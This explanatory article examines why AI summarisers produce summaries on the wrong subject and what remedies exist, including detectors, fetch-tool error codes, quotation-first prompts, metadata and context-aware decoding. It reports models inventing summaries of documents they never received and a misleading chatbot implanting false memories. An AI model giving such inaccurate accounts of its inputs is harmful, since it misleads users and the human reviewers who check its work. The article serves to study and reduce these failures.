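Benchmarks use detectors like these to rank summarising models. On Vectara's leaderboard, one of the best known, each model summarises a private set of articles. A detector called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations. The models receive the text of the articles, so the leaderboard covers only the full-text condition.

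According to Hobbs and Hinson, the table of 22 October 2026 listed hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, higher than the 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four newest models.

Longer summaries are more likely to include an unsupported claim because they make more claims. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error, 9.6% of five-sentence summaries and 18.3% of ten-sentence summaries have at least one. A higher share of summaries with errors therefore doesn't show that newer models misread articles more often. Vectara's researchers have acknowledged limitations in current detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes their replacement, FaithJudge, in which a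 language model judges each output using examples that people have annotated.

Vectara's rate does not count wrong subjects separately. A summary with one invented date counts the same as a summary of an imaginary article, so a rate of 12.1% could include many wrong subjects or none. LLM-AggreFact has the same limitation, because it labels each claim only as supported or unsupported. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes a checker that also labels the type of error, using categories from FRANK, an earlier set of summaries with errors marked by hand. Those categories describe faults in individual statements. Ramprasad and colleagues sorted errors by whether they misrepresented the source or added to it, and by whether the additions were true. A summary on the wrong subject would appear in their data as a series of additions.

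Benchmark operators could roughly count the summaries on the wrong subject, without new labels, by publishing the share of unsupported sentences in each summary. Few summaries would have nearly every sentence unsupported, so a person could read those and pick out the ones on the wrong subject.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when the error is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are on the wrong subject, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are close to those calculated above for three failed sentences out of five.

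| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right subject | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged summaries are on the wrong subject, or

$$\frac{18}{18 + 49} \approx 27\%$$

The detector is still useful because a reviewer has to open 67 documents instead of 1,000, and about 0.2% of the summaries that pass are on the wrong subject, compared with 2% of all summaries. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in nearly three out of four flagged summaries may stop taking the flags seriously. Hobbs and Hinson give this as a reason to accept more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms.

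The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the error is. If only 2 summaries in 1,000 are on the wrong subject, about 3.5% of the same detector's flags are correct. Just over 5% of all summaries would have to be on the wrong subject for half of its flags to be correct. Nobody has measured how common the error is in any of the products discussed here, so a company cannot calculate in advance how many of its flags would be correct.

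A second check on the flagged summaries can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps about 16 of the 18 true alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so about 87% of the remaining flags are right. Two entailment checkers probably make many of the same mistakes, so it is better to pair an entailment check with a comparison of domain labels, which uses different evidence.

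### People as checkers

Companies often rely on human review of flagged summaries as the final safeguard. Research on memory suggests one way this can fail. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study that Sim, Eiger and Kohno posted in September 2026. Participants watched a 25-second animated video of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, which had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the video and answered questions about what they had seen.

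Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the other sign. There were two possible answers, so the misled group did worse than they would have by guessing. They still remembered the video in general, since 96.6% of participants knew whether it showed day or night.

A warning about the source made little difference. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that 46.3% of the misled participants answered correctly when they believed AI had written the text, and 43.4% when they believed a person had.

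Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* concludes that human oversight becomes unreliable if the checker reads a faulty summary before checking the original. The study supports this for checkers who work from memory. It did not test people who could replay the video, so the conclusion may not apply to an editor who has the document open.

The study also tested memory of a detail in a video, not the subject of a document. The researchers edited AI-written summaries to insert the wrong sign, and either sign fitted the rest of the scene. But a summary about neural networks would clash with nearly everything a reader remembered of a paper on oil-filled transformers. Patel and Nicholas recognised invented summaries of their own articles. The memory result gives little reason to doubt that authors can do this, but more reason to doubt an author who approves a date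 or a sample size from memory.

The evidence from written documents is less clear. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an earlier American experiment on misinformation from chatbots. Its 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an accurate or misleading AI summary, and others discussed the article with an accurate or misleading chatbot. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* reports that the misleading summaries led to slightly more false memories than no summary, but the difference could have been due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories, which is a reason not to check a summary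 by discussing it with the chatbot that wrote it.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno's study also includes an error closer to a wrong subject. Before the memory test, they had ChatGPT and Gemini write 20 summaries of the two videos, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Two short clips and one prompt are not enough to estimate a general error rate. A summary that leaves out the collision describes ordinary traffic instead of an accident, yet it can pass an entailment check if every sentence in it is accurate. A person who watches the video first and writes down its main event in a few words would notice the omission at once.

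To detect a summary on the wrong subject, a checker can read the document's abstract or opening and a few pages from the middle, then write one sentence on its subject before reading the summary. This takes a few minutes. It won't catch a wrong sample size, but it should catch a summary that describes a paper on power equipment as a paper on neural networks.

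## How to make such errors rarer

The right remedy depends on how much of the document the model received. Prompting the model to take more care won't help if the article is missing, and a better browsing tool won't help if the model has the whole article but still relies on the title. Each remedy also has a drawback, such as delay, extra computation or refusals to summarise documents the model did receive.

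### Tools that report a failed fetch

When the AI receives no text from the document, the simplest remedy is to act on the browsing tool's record of the failed fetch. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all provide developers with tools that open web pages, and their documentation shows how much each tool reports.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists eight error codes. The code `url_not_accessible` means that the page's server returned an error, such as a 404. Another code covers content that is neither text nor a PDF. These errors appear inside a response that still has the status 200, for success, so a program that checks only the status would treat a failed fetch as a successful one.

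Google's *URL context* describes a tool that returns a retrieval status for each address. The documentation lists paywalled articles and Google Docs as unsupported. The tool tries Google's stored index first and fetches the live page only if the index has no copy, so the text it retrieves may be out of date.

OpenAI's *Web search* describes a record of each search and each page opened, and developers can request a list of every address the model consulted. The descriptions of the record and the list do not mention a status for pages that failed to open. A developer can check whether the requested address is on the list, but its presence may not show whether the model received the article's text.

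The status a tool reports can also be misleading. In March 2026, Agent Ecosystem Testing, an informal project that compares such tools with their documentation, tested Google's tool with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A valid public PDF failed to load in all three runs. A YouTube address, which Google lists as unsupported, returned "success" in all three, with 1,288 to 1,570 tokens. Those tokens could be a short transcript or just the text around the video, and the status doesn't show which.

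When a fetch fails, the software can show the user a fixed message or pass the error to the model and rely on the model to mention it. A fixed message is safer because it cannot describe an imaginary article, but it is less helpful than Bing's reply about Swift, which added background from other sources. The software could combine the two by printing the fixed message above the model's reply. If it passes the error to the model, it should state plainly that the fetch failed and leave out any heading that implies a document is attached, since in Asadi and colleagues' tests, a false sign of an attachment made mirages more common.

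None of this helps if the fetch tool never runs. The model's output determines whether Anthropic's tool runs, and usually whether OpenAI's does. A developer can guard against this by withholding any summary of a link unless the record contains a successful fetch of that address. The user then has to wait for the fetch, and someone has to pay for the text, which Anthropic estimates at about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form.

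### Instructions and training to abstain

Sometimes a document is missing without triggering an error, as when a user forgets to attach a file, and the model has to recognise that it is missing. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to give the model explicit permission to admit uncertainty. Its sample prompt includes wording for the model to use if a report lacks the necessary information. Anthropic claims that this "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no figures.

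In tests, two similar instructions made errors more common. Asadi and colleagues told models to rely on the visual evidence, and Peters and Chin-Yee asked them to avoid inaccuracies. Neither instruction covered what to do if the input was missing, so these results do not refute Anthropic's advice, but a developer should measure an instruction's effect before relying on it.

Other instructions may discourage abstention. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes a sample prompt that tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and carry on. This suits a long programming task, but after a failed upload, a model following it might assume the contents of the file. Another sample prompt in the guide allows the model to stop when it is "concretely blocked". A developer of a summarising tool could add that a missing document always counts as a block. A customer service example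 in OpenAI's guide to the earlier GPT-5.5, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, came closer to this by telling the model to ask for the smallest missing piece of information.

The evidence that training can make models abstain is mostly indirect. Ferrando and colleagues studied unfamiliar names and Kalai and colleagues studied grading, but neither team measured how often a trained model reports that a document is missing.

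A useful measurement would also count needless refusals, because a developer who counted only the invented summaries prevented would overstate the benefit of training. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests arrive without a document, and that training raises the rate at which the model reports this from 50% to 90%. That prevents eight invented summaries. If the same training makes the model refuse 2% of the other 980 requests, users also lose about 20 good summaries. The training may still be worthwhile, since a user notices a refusal at once and can try again, but may never discover that a summary was invented.

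### Checking how much text arrived

Partial text needs a different check, because the fetch succeeds and the model has something to summarise. Anthropic's fetch tool lets developers limit how many tokens of a page enter the context, and cuts off the rest. Anthropic estimates that a large documentation page takes about 25,000 tokens, so a limit of 5,000 would leave only the first fifth.

That fifth may contain none of the article. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a page fetched with this limit ended in the middle of a navigation link, before the tutorial began. Another page used JavaScript, code that runs in the browser, to fill in its content. Anthropic's tool does not support JavaScript, so it returned only the title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu. Claude correctly reported that the tutorial was missing, though it could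 have invented one from the title. This is encouraging, but it comes from one informal test that relied on Claude's descriptions of what it had received.

Software can count the retrieved text without asking the model. In a sample record from Google, the user's prompt takes 27 tokens and the retrieved content 10,309. A very low count would suggest a paywall or an error page. A high count is less conclusive, because menus and formatting add to it. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's comparison, Claude estimated that a page in Markdown, a plain-text format, had 60–65% fewer characters than the ordinary web version. The software can check more reliably by removing the menus before counting and then looking for the document's last heading. For a PDF, it can count characters page by page, since a scanned page may yield none.

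The newer version of Anthropic's tool makes this harder to judge because it lets Claude write code that filters a page before the text enters the context, which saves tokens. If the title has already suggested the wrong subject, the code could search for words from that subject and discard the passages that would have corrected the mistake. This is a possible failure, not a reported one, but a developer who uses the filter should record what it removes.

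The summary can then state which parts of the document the model received. If a hospital finance report opens with a history of nursing, a line such as "Based on pages 1–12 of 140" would warn readers that a summary about nursing might not describe the whole report. The software should generate this line from its own counts, not from the model's output. For a Word file, the line should also mention any comments that the extraction left out.

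Such a line is very easy to produce, but readers may overlook it, as many probably overlooked Apple's small icon. Supplying the missing text is a more complete fix, but it costs more. OpenAI lets developers remove its default limit on how much text a search returns, and warns that this can increase delay and cost.

### Quotations before the summary

Even with the full text in its context, a model can base its summary on the title. For documents longer than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends asking the model for word-for-word quotations before it does the main task. Anthropic's *Cite your sources* gives an example prompt that tells the model to print a numbered list of short, relevant quotations, or "No relevant quotes" if there are none, before answering the question.

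Quoting a document before summarizing it could plausibly prevent a wrong subject, because a copied sentence about oil and windings would appear in the context directly before the summary of the transformer paper. Quotations are also easy to verify. Ordinary software can search the document for each one, and it would have caught the lines that ChatGPT attributed to Guinzburg's essays. Line breaks and hyphens in a PDF cause some false mismatches, but the software can reduce these by ignoring line breaks and hyphens.

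A genuine quotation can still support the wrong reading. "Failure became more likely as the load increased" could describe an electrical transformer or a neural network, and a model that has assumed one meaning may choose sentences that fit it. Quotations from the nursing foreword would also be genuine, but could support the wrong reading too. A developer can ask for quotations from the document's opening, middle and end, or have software pick the passages.

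Anthropic's advice doesn't include a test of the quotation-first prompt. In announcing Citations, a feature that links statements to passages in the source, Anthropic quotes the head of Endex, a customer that builds financial software. He reports that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. He combines two problems and doesn't give the number of documents, so his testimonial is little help in judging whether quotations keep a summary on the right subject.

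A proper test on ordinary documents would need many summaries. If 2% of summaries get the subject wrong and the prompt halves that rate, a tester would need about 2,300 summaries with the prompt and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using documents with deliberately misleading titles would require far fewer summaries. If those titles caused errors in 25% of summaries, about the rate that Shen and colleagues found with misleading names in code, detecting a halving would take about 150 summaries in each group.

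The quotations also make the output longer. Ten quotations of 30 words add 300 words, which is more than many summaries contain, and the user has to read them or, if they are hidden, wait while the model writes them.

### Reliable metadata

Metadata is information about a document, such as its journal, date and subject category. It can correct an ambiguous title. The title "Transformer failure under load" gave odds of 9 to 1 for machine learning in the earlier calculation. Suppose the publisher's record lists the subject as power engineering, and that this entry is 99 times likelier for an electrical engineering paper than for one on machine learning. The odds become

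$$\frac{99}{9} = 11$$

to 1 for electrical engineering before the model receives a word of the body.

A wrong category can mislead the model for the same reason that a correct one helps it, so the category should come from the author or an editor. A category that a program guessed from the title would only repeat the title's evidence, but would look like independent confirmation. Nelson observes that authors rarely mind when software assigns subject codes to their papers, and that hardly anyone complains when a code is wrong. Such mistakes would matter more if a summarising model received the codes. Checking the codes takes staff time, and web pages outside libraries and journals often have no trustworthy category.

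### Context-aware decoding

Prompts and metadata change what the model receives. A different approach, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, called *context-aware decoding*, changes how the software picks each word. The model runs twice at every step, once with the document and once without it. The software favours words that the document made more likely. The score of a word *w* is

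$$\text{score}(w) = (1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{with}}(w) - \alpha \log p_{\text{without}}(w)$$

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0 the method makes no difference, and Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries.

Suppose the model is about to name the field of the transformer paper, and treat "machine learning" as one word. Its probability is 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it. For "electrical" the figures are 0.4 and 0.1. Ordinary decoding favours "machine learning" by 0.5 to 0.4. With α = 0.5, the scores convert to these weights:

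$$\text{machine learning: } \frac{0.5^{1.5}}{0.8^{0.5}} \approx 0.40 \qquad \text{electrical: } \frac{0.4^{1.5}}{0.1^{0.5}} = 0.80$$

Dividing each by their sum gives "electrical" about 0.67 and "machine learning" about 0.33. The document had raised the probability of "electrical", but not by enough to make it the top choice, and the method increased the document's effect. In this example, any α above about 0.12 would have reversed the choice.

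The method makes up for the weak updating that Imran and colleagues measured. It multiplies the document's effect on the log odds by 1 + α. With α = 0.5, a model that makes 48% of the update required by Bayes' rule would make 72% of it. In the earlier calculation, that would raise the final odds for electrical engineering from about 5:1 to about 31:1.

This method works only if the misleading title is present in both runs. In *CoCoA* (2025), which tests a later variant, the prompt without the document asks only for a summary in three sentences. *PrefixNLI* (2025) replaces the document with "[Text omitted]". If the title is removed along with the body, the method strengthens the influence of both. A developer worried about titles should therefore keep the title in the prompt that omits the body.

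Shi and colleagues tested eight models on two collections of news articles. The table shows automatic factual consistency scores, out of 100, for four of the models.

| Model | CNN-DM, ordinary | CNN-DM, context-aware | XSUM, ordinary | XSUM, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 81.7 | 87.0 | 38.2 | 45.6 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 68.3 | 77.5 | 42.2 | 63.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 | 87.8 | 47.7 | 66.4 |
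| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 | 93.1 | 29.8 | 35.0 |

Context-aware decoding raised the score for all eight models. FLAN-T5, the only instruction-tuned family in the test, gained the least, which suggests that today's chatbots might gain less than the older models did. The scores also don't measure how often a summary gets the subject wrong. In one published example, an Irish actor's obituary was summarized with both methods, and both summaries were about an actor's death. Ordinary decoding gave the wrong first name and an age that was not in the article, and context-aware decoding left out both details.

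Context-aware decoding doesn't help when no document arrives, so it would not have helped with Willison's invented addresses. The two runs receive the same input and give every word the same probability. The score, (1 + α) log *p* − α log *p*, then reduces to log *p*, and the model writes what it would have written anyway. Shi and colleagues note more generally that a context with no influence on the output leaves the result unchanged.

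If a search returns pages on the wrong subject, such as articles about the film *Overdrawn at the Memory Bank*, the method pushes a summary of Nicholas's essay further towards the film. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) objects that this family of methods assumes the context is trustworthy, and proposes weighing the context against the model's prior knowledge at each step. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) reports that the adjustment can also spoil a correct answer. On one question, a model with ordinary decoding and the relevant text correctly answered Sam Elliott, but context-aware decoding and two of its variants all produced Woody Harrelson.

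Several variants try to apply the adjustment more selectively. AdaCAD changes α at each word according to how far the two runs disagree (*CoRect*, 2026). In *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead added a bonus to words that occur in the source. They compared the methods on news summaries and on questions about documents in which someone had replaced the true answer with another name. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

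| Method | Consistency score, CNN/DM | Consistency score, XSum | Correct answers on altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 94.6 | 45.8 | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 87.7 | 42.8 | 86.5% |
| Bonus scaled to the document's influence | 97.2 | 66.9 | 34.9% |

The bonus did best on ordinary news and worst on the altered documents. A misleading title is more like the altered documents, because the text contradicts what the model would otherwise write. The best method for news summaries may therefore be a poor choice for preventing a wrong subject. The comparison's main results also omit ordinary decoding, so they can't show how much any of these methods improves on it.

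With its second run, context-aware decoding takes twice the computation of ordinary decoding, according to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). The total may be lower for a long document, since the second run does not have to process it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues list a figure of less than 0.002% of the model's own computation, but this covers only the method's additional arithmetic and apparently not the second run.

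A bigger obstacle is that context-aware decoding needs the probabilities of possible next words, which OpenAI does not support returning for GPT-6.2. A company that builds a summarising tool on GPT-6.2 therefore cannot use the method, although OpenAI could use it internally and anyone can use it with an open model. OpenAI also does not support changing GPT-6.2's temperature, so developers cannot lower it to 0. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, overgeneralised conclusions were far less common at temperature 0.

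### What publishers can do

Publishers control both the page a tool fetches and any AI summary they display beside it. A publisher that wants to keep a tool out can send a clear refusal, such as HTTP status 403, instead of a sign-up page with a success status. A publisher that permits the tool can offer the article as plain text that does not depend on JavaScript.

For summaries on their own pages, it is safest to show the author's abstract first and put the AI summary behind a tab, as the ACM did after authors complained. A date on the label helps readers tell whether the summary predates a correction to the paper. The label could also include the model's name and whether the model received the abstract or the full article.

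Authors also need a quick way to correct an error. Nelson suggested that the ACM let authors edit the summaries directly, as people edit a wiki, perhaps after logging in. That would have spared Williams-Hoffman weeks of messages about her 51 samples. He wonders whether editing might be a feature of the ACM's paid service, but charging authors to correct a publisher's false statements about their papers would be hard to justify. The publisher would have to keep a history of the edits, since some authors might use them to promote their work. It would also have to make sure that the next automatic update did not restore the error. A button that hides the summary while someone investigates would be simpler to build.

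Nelson would also like several summaries of each paper for different readers, such as schoolchildren and researchers in other fields. These would compete less with the abstract, but an author would have more text to check.

Authors cannot correct every summary in an archive. Nelson points out that many are unreachable, since the ACM's journal began in 1954. Much of the older work will never have a summary if each one needs its author's approval. If summaries appear unless an author objects, errors in the summaries of those older papers may stay up indefinitely. For such papers, a publisher could run entailment checks as a final filter and withhold any summary that fails. The checks would wrongly remove some good summaries, but readers would still have the abstract if the paper has one.
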